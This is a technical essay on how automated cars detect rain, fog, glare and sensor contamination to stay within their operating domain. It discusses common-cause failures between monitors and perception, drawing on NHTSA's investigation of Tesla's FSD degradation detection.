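A typical rain sensor shines infrared light into the windshield at an angle where dry glass reflects it back to a detector. Drops on the outside let some of the light escape. The sensor therefore measures how wet a few square centimeters of glass are, which is enough to control the wipers but does not give a rainfall rate in millimeters per hour.

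The reading also depends on the car's speed. If drops fall at 6 m/s onto a windshield inclined at 30 degrees to the horizontal, about three times as much water hits the glass when the car is moving at 20 m/s as when it is stationary, ignoring the airflow around the car. A developer can correct for speed, but spray from a truck is harder to correct for.

Wiper activity is a cruder but useful signal. *Vehicles as sensors* (Bartos, Park and colleagues, 2018) collected wiper data from almost 70 cars and used dashboard video to establish when it was raining. The wipers were a better indicator of whether it was raining than rain gauges or weather radar. However, people controlled those wipers or could override them. In a driverless car, the rain sensor usually controls the wipers, so their state adds little to the sensor's own measurement.

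Lidar can also detect rain, although raindrops weaken its light less than fog does. According to *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect on the Performance of Automotive LiDAR Sensors*, a cubic meter of foggy air holds about a million droplets, roughly a thousand times as many as the same volume of rainy air. How rain affects the lidar's data depends on the laser. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) found that heavy rain produced scattered false points in data from a 905 nm lidar, while a 1550 nm lidar mainly lost points and signal strength, with some false points close by.

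Converting rain's effects on lidar to millimeters per hour is difficult. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) used chamber rain of 15, 33 and 55 mm/h and found that heavier rain did not always produce more false points. It concludes that lidar can show how much the sensor has degraded but cannot directly give the rainfall rate. *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021) estimates the rate with a probabilistic model.

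This is difficult partly because the same rainfall rate can consist of many small drops or fewer large ones. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that rainfall intensity cannot explain changes in lidar data without drop sizes and the local distribution of the rain. Some newer datasets supply this information. The recordings behind *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), made on a test track with sprinklers and targets 10 to 112 m away, include measured rain intensity, drop sizes and visibility.

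Rain also changes quickly. Linnhoff and colleagues recorded a rise from 4 to over 10 mm/h and back within 20 seconds, during which the example car would travel 400 m. If the rate rose and fell evenly and was 4 mm/h for the rest of the minute, the one-minute average would be about 5 mm/h. A car with a limit of 10 mm/h would be inside its domain by that average but outside it by the peak rate, so the limit needs the stated averaging time that Khastgir calls for.

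### Darkness and glare

Darkness is one of the easier conditions to measure. A camera adjusts its exposure time and gain to keep the image usable, and scene brightness is roughly proportional to pixel value divided by the product of exposure time and gain. If a camera needs 0.1 ms at a gain of 1 to produce a mid-gray image by day, and 10 ms at a gain of 8 in the evening, the evening scene is about 800 times darker. A dark truck just ahead can make the surroundings seem darker than they are, but the system can use the time and the car's position to work out whether the sun is up.

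Glare is harder to quantify. Systems usually estimate it from the number and position of saturated pixels. A saturated pixel has reached its maximum value, so it gives only a lower limit on brightness. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that headlights at night, or the sun at the end of a tunnel, can saturate even cameras with a high dynamic range. Esfahani (2021), in *Robust Glare Detection*, notes that the appearance of glare varies with shutter speed and exposure, so a detector developed for one camera may fail on another. Glare can also occur when the sun is outside the image. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) describes how sunlight reflected from a wet road can overexpose the lane markings.

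Direct sunlight also affects some lidars. In Darmstadt, the Velodyne and Blickfeld sensors produced false points in the direction of the sun, with the Velodyne's appearing above about 20,000 lux. The Ouster was unaffected. The angles of the false points closely matched the calculated position of the sun. A car can therefore use its route and the time to predict, several minutes in advance, where it will drive into a low sun, but not whether clouds will cover the sun.

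### Learned weather and visibility estimates

A neural network can estimate a weather class or a visibility in meters from the whole image, without an explicit model of fog. It does not obviously need an object at a known distance, but its training images must resemble the conditions the car will encounter. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, found only a few studies of weather recognition in traffic and no dedicated benchmarks.

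Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026), in *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, have since built one. They trained four networks on about 9,100 labeled images, mostly not of streets, and tested them on 1,886 street images. The classes were clear, rain, snow, fog and sand. They then adapted the networks using unlabeled street images. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged equally over the five classes except in the last two columns.

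| Network | Original kind of image | Street, before adaptation | Street, after adaptation | Clear street images only, before | Clear street images only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 68.4 | 85.2 | 43.8 | 63.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.5 | 74.3 | 83.7 | 78.1 | 64.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.1 | 62.4 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 50.3 |
| VGG16-BN | 93.7 | 58.3 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 64.3 |

Adaptation greatly improved fog recognition, to at least 96 percent in all four networks. But the networks still classified between 36 and 50 percent of clear street images as bad weather, so a car that stopped whenever such a network reported bad weather would be of little use. Two of the networks became worse at recognizing clear scenes, so the results don't support Maghsoumi and colleagues' claim that adaptation preserves performance in clear weather. The team also used accuracy on the labeled street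 images to decide when to stop training, so the networks would probably do somewhat worse in a new city.

Networks that estimate visibility in meters are also less accurate in unfamiliar places. Mourning, Wang and Murray (2025), in *AIR-VIEW*, gathered 147,182 images from 444 weather camera sites, most of them in the United States, each with a reading from a visibility sensor at the site. They also trained four networks on earlier datasets and tested them on the new images. A ResNet-50 trained on synthetic images of foggy roads with visibilities of up to 250 m had an average error of 1.58 m on that dataset and 4.75 miles (7.6 km) on the real images. Training on the real images reduced the error to 1.77 miles.

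This comparison is a harder test than a car's task. A network trained only on visibility up to 250 m cannot be expected to report 10 miles. If it reported 250 m on a clear day, the estimate would be miles off but would still correctly place visibility above 150 m. The published errors do not show how often the networks would have been on the wrong side of that limit, and the dataset could hardly show it either, since only 28 of its images have a visibility below one mile. Mourning and colleagues also warn that image-based estimates work poorly at night.

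There is therefore little evidence for any of these methods at visibilities near 150 m. The stereo method's errors were measured at visibilities up to 80 m, and Lee's tests used much denser fog. Before relying on any of these methods, the developer of the example car would need open-air recordings at visibilities of perhaps 100 to 250 m, made with a reference instrument beside the road and in places that the training data did not include.

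### Why "light fog" is not enough

*Image based fog density estimation* divides existing methods into those that return a level, such as light or heavy fog, and those that return a number. Levels are easier to label, but their meaning varies. *FogDrive* sets "light", "moderate" and "dense" fog at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. Meteorologists call it fog when visibility is below 1,000 m, and a French road standard sets the threshold at 400 m. Under either definition, "light" might reasonably describe fog with a visibility of 300 m as well as the 165 m fog in *FogDrive*.

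The example car's limit of 150 m falls between two of *FogDrive*'s levels. If a classifier assigns each image to the nearest level, it labels everything from about 133 m upward "light", so even a perfect classifier couldn't always tell whether the car is inside its ODD. The car also can't calculate a safe speed from a label, because the stopping formula requires a distance.

Labels also make errors hard to assess. If a network estimates visibility at 155 m and a reference instrument shows 140 m, the error is 15 m, and the developer can add a suitable margin. If the network outputs "light" where a person chose "moderate", the mismatch may only reflect different definitions of those words. Linnhoff and colleagues criticize several widely used driving datasets for describing the weather without measured rain rates or visibility. A label can still help the car choose between measurement methods,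 since Koschmieder's law suits fog but not rain or snow.

### Patchy fog

The formula V = 3/β assumes that fog has the same density all along the line of sight. If the density varies, visibility is the distance at which β, summed over every meter, reaches 3. Suppose the air around the car has a visibility of 1,000 m, so that β is 0.003, and a fog bank with a visibility of 50 m begins 80 m ahead. The first 80 m add 0.24 to the sum. Inside the bank β is 0.06, so the sum reaches 3 after another 46 m. Visibility ahead of the car is therefore 126 m, but a sensor that measures the air at the bumper shows 1,000 m.

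At 20 m/s the car reaches the fog bank in 4 seconds. It needs 70 m to stop, so it has to recognize the bank within half a second to stop before entering it. Lee's method would not help, because it measures only the nearest 3 m of air. The stereo method followed real changes in density as the car drove through them, but it assumes uniform fog within its local map. Averaging adds to the delay. The visibility instrument in Darmstadt produced only one value per minute.

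Distant objects are more useful here, because their contrast depends on all the fog in between. If posts at 60 m look normal but those at 120 m have nearly vanished, the fog probably thickens somewhere between them. Lidars that record the full waveform might also help, since they store the strength of the returning light at every distance instead of reducing it to a few points. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides 12,000 simulated frames of such data in uneven fog, along with real recordings. It is meant for recovering objects hidden by fog, but a rise in backscattered light could also mark the edge of a fog bank. However, the echo from droplets 80 m away is weak, and in Darmstadt nearly all the fog echoes came from within 10 m.

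## When the monitor and the driving perception fail together

The example car measures fog with its cameras and lidar, and it uses the same sensors to find pedestrians and other vehicles. A fog bank can therefore impair both functions at once. The concern takes the form of a short argument:

1. The ODD monitor matters most when something has impaired task perception, the sensing and learned components that find road users, lanes and obstacles.
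2. Fog, glare, spray and dust are common causes of such impairment.
3. The monitor often uses the same sensors, training data or neural network as task perception.
4. Conditions that impair task perception are therefore likely to impair the monitor too.

If this is right, the monitor is least reliable when it is most needed. However, two functions that share a sensor don't always fail together. Fog can hide a pedestrian almost completely in a camera image, while the gray veil over the scene makes the fog itself obvious. The size of the risk depends on what the two functions share.

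### What the two functions can share

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes two functions fail together. The table lists what can expose the monitor and task perception to such a failure.

| Shared element | Example | What can disable both | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One camera supplies both | Glare or dirt on that camera | A second camera elsewhere on the car |
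| Training data | Both networks learned from the same recordings | Dust, if the recordings contain almost none | Recordings from other places and seasons |
| Computation | One network produces both outputs | An early processing step that discards faint detail | Separate processing of the raw data |
| Physics | A camera and a lidar both use light | Fog, which scatters light | Radar, which uses radio waves |

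Removing one shared element leaves the others in place. Two cameras with separate networks and separate training data still look through the same fog.

Whether two sensors fail independently also depends on the cause of the failure. Darkness disables a camera but doesn't affect lidar, which supplies its own light. Fog degrades both sensors because its droplets scatter the light they rely on.

### How much a shared cause matters

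Suppose there is fog 1 percent of the time, and the monitor and the driving perception each fail 20 percent of the time in fog and never otherwise. Each then fails 0.2 percent of the time on average. A developer who multiplied these averages would expect them to fail together 0.002 × 0.002 of the time, or 4 in a million.

That is far too low, because all the failures occur in the same 1 percent of driving time. If the two functions fail independently during fog, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 in 10,000. If they always fail together, it is 0.01 × 0.2, or 2 in 1,000. The last column of the table applies this to a car that drives ten hours a day.

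| Assumption | Share of driving time in which both fail | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average rates multiplied | 4 in 1,000,000 | 53 seconds |
| Independent during fog | 4 in 10,000 | 1.5 hours |
| Failures coincide | 2 in 1,000 | 7.3 hours |

For anything in between, the joint rate depends on the correlation ρ between the two failures during fog:

P(both fail) = 0.01 × (0.04 + 0.16ρ).

A correlation of 0.5 gives a joint failure rate of 1.2 in 1,000. The correlation can also be negative. At ρ = −0.25 the joint rate is zero, because the monitor works whenever task perception fails, even though it misses a fifth of all fog.

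Independence during fog is an optimistic assumption, because fog varies in density. Suppose fog is thin half the time, when each function fails 5 percent of the time, and dense the other half, when each fails 35 percent of the time. The average is still 20 percent. But the two now fail together in 6.25 percent of fog instead of 4 percent, even if only the density links their failures. More generally, let p(c) and m(c) be the probabilities that task perception and the monitor fail under conditions c. If the failures are independent once c is fixed, then

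P(both fail) = E[p]·E[m] + Cov(p, m),

where E is the average over all driving and Cov is the covariance. The covariance is positive when the same conditions are difficult for both functions. A well-chosen monitor makes it small or negative by working best where task perception works worst.

Reliability engineers often describe shared causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures affects both components at once. The usual symbol for this fraction is β, but since β already stands for the extinction coefficient of fog, call it κ. If each component fails with probability Q, then

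P(both fail) = κQ + (1 − κ)²Q².

With Q = 0.002, the joint failure rate is 4 in a million at κ = 0 and 2 in 1,000 at κ = 1. A rate of 4 in 10,000 corresponds to κ ≈ 0.2. When failures are rare, the second term is tiny, so κ is roughly the probability that the monitor fails given that task perception has failed.

For redundant hardware, engineers commonly use values between 1 and 10 percent. Even 10 percent would give a rate of only about 2 in 10,000 here, half the rate for failures that are independent during fog. The model also has no term for the weather. The same two functions can have κ ≈ 0.2 over a whole year and κ = 0 within fog of constant density, so a developer cannot reuse a value from one set of conditions in another.

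### Tesla's degradation detection system

A US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, centers on failures of this kind. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 driver assistance feature, not an ADS, so the human driver is the fallback. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, noted in a message to Tesla that its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times.

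FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver. An ODD monitor for visibility would do much the same job in a driverless car.

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in which cars using FSD entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency had identified nine crashes by March 18, 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

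In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar environments, where the system also failed to detect the conditions or gave too little warning. In each of these, FSD lost track of or never detected a vehicle ahead in its path.

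The driving perception and the monitor therefore failed together in real traffic, but the crashes do not show how strongly the two failures are correlated. NHTSA looked for crashes, which are most likely when the perception misses a vehicle and the driver gets no warning, so many would involve both failures even if the failures were independent. NHTSA's file does not include drives on which a timely alert prevented a crash. It may also be missing some crashes, because Tesla described limits in its data and labeling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

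Tesla began developing an update to the system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated system. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

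ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reports that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive itself and drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also rejects the premise that glare blinds the cameras. In Rev's transcript *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he says that Tesla uses "direct photon count", which bypasses the processor that normally turns a camera's raw data into an image. He says that this processing washes out the picture, and that without it the car can drive almost straight at the sun. He adds that the system probably sees slightly better in fog than the average person.

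The monitor and the driving perception both lose any detail that the image processor discards. Bypassing the processor would remove this shared source of failure, but it could not recover light that fog has scattered or the true brightness of a saturated pixel. Even a camera that matched human eyesight in fog would need a monitor to detect when the vehicle should slow down.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. The agency asked Tesla to describe which reduced visibility conditions the system recognizes, which of those make it hand over control, and which conditions it cannot recognize. Tesla can answer the last part from crash reviews and tests, but these don't cover conditions that haven't been tested or come up in a crash.

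NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognize an obscurity once it comes into view, and how long the delay is before any alert. For two versions of the system's "vision failsafe", it asks how many training images show fog, glare or dust, and how often the failsafe was right and wrong. Those counts would show the failsafe's overall error rates. To find how those errors correlate with failures of the driving perception, Tesla would also have to match them with moments when FSD missed a vehicle.

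Another request concerns a 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, which turned from red to yellow and lost its chime. This matters because a warning doesn't help a driver who overlooks it. The agency says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene. The human fallback therefore depends partly on the monitor. The example car has no driver to notice the danger if the monitor and the driving perception fail together.

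Sriram and Shepardson explain that NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. Tesla's answers to NHTSA's requests were due on August 12, but the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until September 23 for eight of them. The answer about conditions the system cannot recognize was still due on August 12. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall, a closure or Tesla's answers. The answers may never become public, since Tesla requested confidentiality for all of an earlier response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

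### Whether recognizing fog is the easier task

A developer who uses one camera for both the monitor and the driving perception can argue that recognizing fog is easier than finding a pedestrian in it. Fog usually covers most of the image and lasts for many seconds. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a pedestrian 70 m away is about 49 pixels tall and 14 wide, or 0.03 percent of a two-megapixel image. As fog thickens, the pedestrian becomes harder to find while the fog becomes easier to recognize. If this holds, the two failures could be negatively correlated.

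The weather networks that Maghsoumi and colleagues adapted to street images provide some support for this. They recognized nearly all the fog, though they also raised many false alarms on clear images, which suggests that some of that success may come from raising the alarm too often. But the example car has to decide whether visibility is at least 150 m, which is harder than deciding whether there is fog.

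Glare is a harder case for the reply. Software can easily count the pixels that a low sun saturates, but on many drives pixels saturate when nothing important is hidden. The monitor has to judge whether the glare covers something that matters, and saturated pixels contain no information about what lies behind them. It could warn whenever glare covers the lane ahead, but many of those warnings would be false alarms. Raising the threshold to reduce them would make the monitor miss more dangerous glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla about this tradeoff, including what changes the company made to reduce unnecessary braking and slowdowns related to poor visibility.

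A monitor can handle a uniform gray image if the developer has planned for it. It does not have to distinguish fog from a failed camera or the back of a truck, because the car should not keep driving on such an image in any case. A monitor that relies on the list of detected objects could still fail, because the list would be empty, as it would be on a deserted road.

The image also turns gray too late. When visibility is 150 m, the car's limit, the road 20 m ahead still keeps 67 percent of its contrast, so much of the picture looks normal. By the time even the road 10 m ahead has faded to 5 percent of its contrast, visibility is down to 10 m. A monitor that reacted only then would give no warning in nearly the whole range of dangerous fog.

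The reply fails for a patch that hides a single object. A plume of dust or a cloud of exhaust covering 20 by 60 pixels, or 0.06 percent of the image, could hide the pedestrian at 70 m and would hardly change the average contrast. Looking for small areas without detail would not help, because sky, walls and bare asphalt contain thousands of them. To tell a harmless patch from a dangerous one, the monitor would need information about what is behind it, which task perception has just failed to provide.

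### Adding a sensor with different physics

Automotive radar typically uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the diameter of a fog droplet, so fog weakens them very little. A monitor that uses radar therefore avoids the camera's weakness in fog, but radar alone cannot reveal fog that barely affects its signal. The monitor can instead compare radar with the camera. If radar tracks a car 90 m ahead and the camera does not detect it, something has probably impaired the camera. This check does not work on an empty road because it needs an object for the two sensors to detect.

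Musk has defended removing radar by arguing that ordinary radar adds more noise than information. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision" but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radars are now widely available. Its broader case is weaker because it infers that Tesla knew radar would fill a safety gap from the title of an internal document, "Radar Saves Us", while acknowledging that the contents are unknown. NHTSA has requested the material behind that document.

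Musk's objection has some merit for driving perception, which must decide whether to brake when radar and camera disagree. It is weaker for a monitor, because the disagreement is evidence that one of the sensors is failing, although frequent false radar echoes would still cause frequent false alarms.

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor that checks whether two networks, one using camera images and the other lidar data, detect the same objects within a safety zone around the car. The monitor calculates this zone from the car's speed, steering angle and other values. Laboratory tests on a model car showed how the monitor behaves in chosen scenarios, but they were qualitative and cannot show how strongly failures would be correlated in real fog.

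If both sensors miss the same object, their lists still agree, so the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose that in fog each sensor misses an object 20 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, exactly one sensor misses the object 32 percent of the time, which triggers an alarm, and both miss it 4 percent of the time, which does not. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the alarm rate falls to 16 percent and the rate at which both sensors miss the object rises to 12 percent. With full correlation, there are no alarms, and both sensors miss the object 20 percent of the time. A developer who judged the monitor by how rarely the sensors disagreed would therefore prefer the version that fails to detect the most shared misses.

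Fog weakens both camera contrast and lidar echoes, so camera and lidar failures are likely to be somewhat correlated. Radar should reduce the correlation more than lidar does, but a different sensor helps only if the software uses its data. Aslam and colleagues describe a 2016 crash in which neither the driver nor Tesla's Autopilot recognized a white-sided truck against a bright sky. The lack of contrast affected both the driver's eyes and the camera. The car did not brake, although it also had a forward radar.

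### Monitoring the perception itself

Another approach is to check the driving perception directly for signs of trouble. If the car ahead disappears from the list of tracked objects without turning off the road or pulling away, fog may have hidden it. Low confidence scores and detections that flicker from one frame to the next are also warning signs. The perception software already produces the data for these checks, and they bear directly on whether the car can still detect obstacles, which is what the safety argument has to show.

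Tracking can reveal that the perception has lost an object, but it can't reveal an object that the perception never detected. NHTSA's description of the additional Tesla crashes includes both kinds of failure. If FSD never detected a vehicle, there would be no broken track or low score, and the road would appear empty.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, also point out that difficult conditions can make a network's confidence high when it is wrong and low when it is right. They train a monitor on the network's mistakes instead of relying on its confidence. They run an object detector on labeled images and record whether it made a mistake on each one, along with the weather, type of scene, time of day and image contrast. An algorithm then groups similar conditions into clusters, each with a typical example called a prototype. For one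 prototype, a clear day on a city street with an image contrast of 0.67, the monitor predicts no mistake.

How strongly new conditions o belong to a cluster depends on their distance from its prototype p:

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²),

where σ describes the spread of the cluster. Conditions identical to the prototype have μ = 1, and conditions at a distance of σ have μ = 0.5. Each cluster gives a rule that a person can read and check, such as "expect mistakes at night in rain". On the driving data that Salvi and colleagues used, their monitor increased safety more than other current monitors while keeping the vehicle available for its trips.

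Training the monitor on the detector's mistakes could make the correlation between their failures negative, because the monitor learns where the detector is weak. In the fog example, suppose the monitor still misses 20 percent of all fog but only 5 percent of the fog in which task perception fails. The joint failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000, a quarter of the rate for independent failures.

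The benefit depends on where the monitor gets its inputs. During training, the weather can come from human labels on the images, but on the road the car has to measure it. If a network estimates the weather from the same camera the object detector uses, the monitor and the detector share a sensor again. Image contrast has the same problem, although low contrast at least tends to be visible in the image it affects.

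Rare conditions also provide few mistakes to learn from. Salvi and colleagues attach a margin of v·√(γ(1 − γ)/n) to a rate γ measured on n images, where v is about 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If the detector makes mistakes on 20 of 1,000 images in a cluster, its error rate is 2 percent, give or take 0.9 percentage points. If it makes mistakes on 4 of 20 fog images, the rate is 20 percent, give or take 18 points.

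Perception can fail inside the ODD, for example when a person wears an unusual costume, and it can work well outside the ODD. A self-assessment alarm therefore does not prove that the car has left its ODD, but it is still a reason to slow down, and it can reveal a problem that the developer did not write into the ODD. If visibility is 120 m and perception still detects every object, the example car is outside its ODD, and detecting the exit requires another measurement.

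### Separate training data

In the method of Salvi and colleagues, the monitor's training data need not overlap with the data that engineers use to retrain the detector. Separate data are useful because a detector usually makes fewer mistakes on images it has trained on, so a monitor that learned from those images would overestimate the detector's reliability.

Training the monitor on separate data can also keep it from having the same gaps as the driving perception. Suppose that both are trained on a shared set that lacks a kind of fog making up 10 percent of all fog, and that both always fail in it. In the remaining fog they fail independently, each often enough that it fails in 20 percent of fog overall. The joint failure rate is then about 1.1 in 1,000. If the developer instead trains the monitor on other data whose gaps are unrelated, the rate falls to 0.4 in 1,000.

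But the gaps may be related. Images collected on ordinary days will include little dense fog, and a second collection made the same way will have the same shortage. Even the large *AIR-VIEW* dataset has almost no images of poor visibility. To reduce the correlation, the developer has to record the rare conditions deliberately, because dividing the existing images between two teams is not enough.

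The developer can measure how often the two fail together by collecting cases where task perception failed in fog and counting how many times the monitor also failed. If the monitor worked in all of 59 independent cases, its miss rate in such cases would be below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. Frames from one fog bank count as one case because they share the same density, light and road. If task perception fails in one fog bank in five, the developer would need about 300 fog banks to find 59 failures. Ten failures with no misses would rule out only miss rates above 26 percent, which is too few to show that the monitor does better than the 20 percent expected from independent failures.

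## Telling a dirty or failing sensor from bad weather

When the example car's front camera loses contrast, the cause may be fog on the road or dirt on the lens. If either one keeps the car from recognizing obstacles more than 40 m away, the car has to slow to about 14 m/s, because the stopping formula uses only the distance. The car should slow down, or stop if it can recognize nothing at all, without waiting to find the cause.

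What the car should do next depends on the cause. It can wash a dirty lens in seconds, but it has to drive out of fog or wait for it to clear. A failed sensor needs to be replaced. James, Puhlfürst and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of LIDAR Sensor Contaminations with Deep Neural Networks*, point out that washing removes dirt and salt, snow and ice need heat, and neither washing nor heating repairs a damaged cover.

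Whether the car is inside its ODD also depends on what is degrading the sensor's view. If the lens is dirty, the true visibility may be 2,000 m, well within the car's limit. If the system mistakes fog for dirt, the car uses up its washer fluid and keeps driving outside its domain. The opposite error makes the car wait for fog to lift when the weather is already clear, and its operator may take the rest of the fleet off the road.

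Published classifications do not always separate a dirty sensor from bad weather. *SoildNet* (2019) shows fog as a type of soiling, alongside mud and raindrops. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems by origin and puts mud on a sensor cover in the same environmental class as rain and fog, partly to match two safety standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but cannot cope with the conditions. This grouping suits a safety analysis, but an automated car needs to distinguish mud from fog to decide whether to wash its lens.

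### How each problem appears in the data

| Problem | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Similar weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | Dark or blurred patch in a fixed place | Missing sector, echoes from the cover | Large loss when wet, small when dry | Dense fog, if it covers everything |
| Droplets | Distorted spots that may run | Fewer points | Weaker echoes behind a water film | Rain |
| Ice | Blurred area that spreads | Echoes from the cover, fewer distant points | Little effect until it melts | Fog or falling snow |
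| Condensation | Low contrast at every distance | Fewer points or none | Weaker echoes if water collects | Fog |
| Misalignment | Objects shifted in one direction | Tilted or shifted point cloud | Constant error in direction | None |
| Ageing | Dead pixels | Shorter range, more noise | Weaker echoes | Haze |

Mud can disable a lidar almost completely. In *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, engineers spread mud on a lidar to reproduce a day's off-road driving in Nevada. The echoes from a target 5 m away lost up to 95.1 percent of their strength, and up to 99.9 percent of the points disappeared. Strong artificial sunlight cut the echo strength by 47 percent but the number of points by only 1.6 percent. A monitor that tracked only echo strength might therefore trigger sensor cleaning in strong sunlight.

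Condensation is the sensor fault that looks most like fog. According to *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a thin layer of moisture on a lens reduces contrast and makes the image hazy. *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* reports that the tiny droplets in dew can blind a lidar completely, whereas larger drops reduce the number of points on a target.

Rain affects lidar in several places at once. *Weather Classification Using an Automotive LIDAR Sensor* distinguishes water on the sensor's cover, drops in the air and changes to the target. Wet asphalt, for example, absorbs laser light, so even a clean lidar can lose its echoes from the road.

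Misalignment can cause errors in a monitor that compares sensors, even though it doesn't look like weather. Bumpy roads can shift a camera on its mount, one of the faults modeled in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). An error of 1 degree shifts the measured position of an object 70 m away by 1.2 m. Each sensor's output still looks normal on its own, but the detections no longer match, and the monitor may register this as one sensor missing the object in fog.

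Sensors also degrade slowly with age. A lidar's laser weakens and its detector becomes noisier, while a radar's amplifier loses gain. If a lidar's echoes lost 2 percent of their strength every month, nobody would notice on a single drive, but the loss would reach about 22 percent in a year. An operator could detect the loss by cleaning each sensor at the depot every week and then measuring the same target.

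### Tests that separate the causes

Dirt stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves. The example car travels 100 m in five seconds, and the edge of a mud splash should still lie on the same pixels. The monitor has to look for edges, because a clear sky or uniform fog also leaves many pixels unchanged. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that thick mud dries quickly and stays put but water and foam move, so the test can miss them. Scratches and dead pixels also stay in place, but washing won't remove them.

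An even film of condensation has no edges, but its effect on contrast does not depend on distance. If the film lets through a share τ of the contrast, an object's contrast at distance d is

C(d) = C₀·τ·e^(−βd),

where C₀ is its contrast in clear air through a clean lens and β is the extinction coefficient of the fog. A film with τ = 0.5 halves the contrast at 20 m and at 80 m. Fog with a visibility of 150 m leaves 67 percent at 20 m but only 20 percent at 80 m. On a plot of ln C against distance, fog changes the slope and an even film lowers the whole line.

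Measuring one object's contrast at two distances still gives the right visibility through such a film, because τ cancels out. It does not cancel out when the system checks whether a mapped post 160 m away keeps 5 percent of its contrast, so the film can make that check wrong.

Lidar echoes allow a similar comparison, because dirt on the cover weakens near and far echoes by the same factor. The monitor must compare echoes from several distances, since a single weak echo is ambiguous. Jati, Molan and colleagues warn in *ANZIL* that data from a wet lidar 5 m from an object can resemble data from a clean one 20 m away. An ageing laser also weakens all echoes equally, but over months.

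Dirt can also produce its own echoes. James and colleagues used lidar returns from within 160 cm of the sensor, where their test setup contained no other objects. On the road, fog droplets also return echoes from this region, but these vary from frame to frame and appear in many directions, whereas echoes from dried mud keep the same directions. *Development of technology to distinguish contaminants using LiDAR near-field point cloud* (Kim, 2026) applied the idea to data from over 22,000 km of driving in the United States, using twelve features of the returns to distinguish eight contaminants.

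For radar, the monitor can check whether echoes from the road, guardrails or mapped signs have disappeared. Fog hardly weakens radar, so losing all of these echoes suggests a blocked cover or a fault. In *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025) spread mud on a plastic plate in front of a radar and simulated a target 30 m away. One kind of mud weakened the 77 GHz echo by 16.5 dB when wet and by 7 dB after drying for ten minutes in an oven at 42 °C.

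Since echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, a loss of X dB multiplies the radar's range by 10^(−X/40). The wet mud would leave 39 percent of the range and the partly dried mud 67 percent. The true loss may be larger, because another instrument measured 16 dB for a single pass through the same kind of mud. That implies a round-trip loss of 32 dB, which would leave 16 percent of the range. Kang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

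If a camera is blind but the radar beside it still works, the cause could be fog or dirt on the camera. Dry mud blocks a camera but has much less effect on radar, and *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites a finding that a layer of ice has no impact on radar. Dust in the air produces the same pattern. In trials on mining trucks, described in *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem Intelligence*, radar range stayed stable in conditions that degrade cameras and lidar. A monitor may also lack the evidence it needs because production radars often output only a filtered list of targets. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* notes that later software cannot recover what the filter removed.

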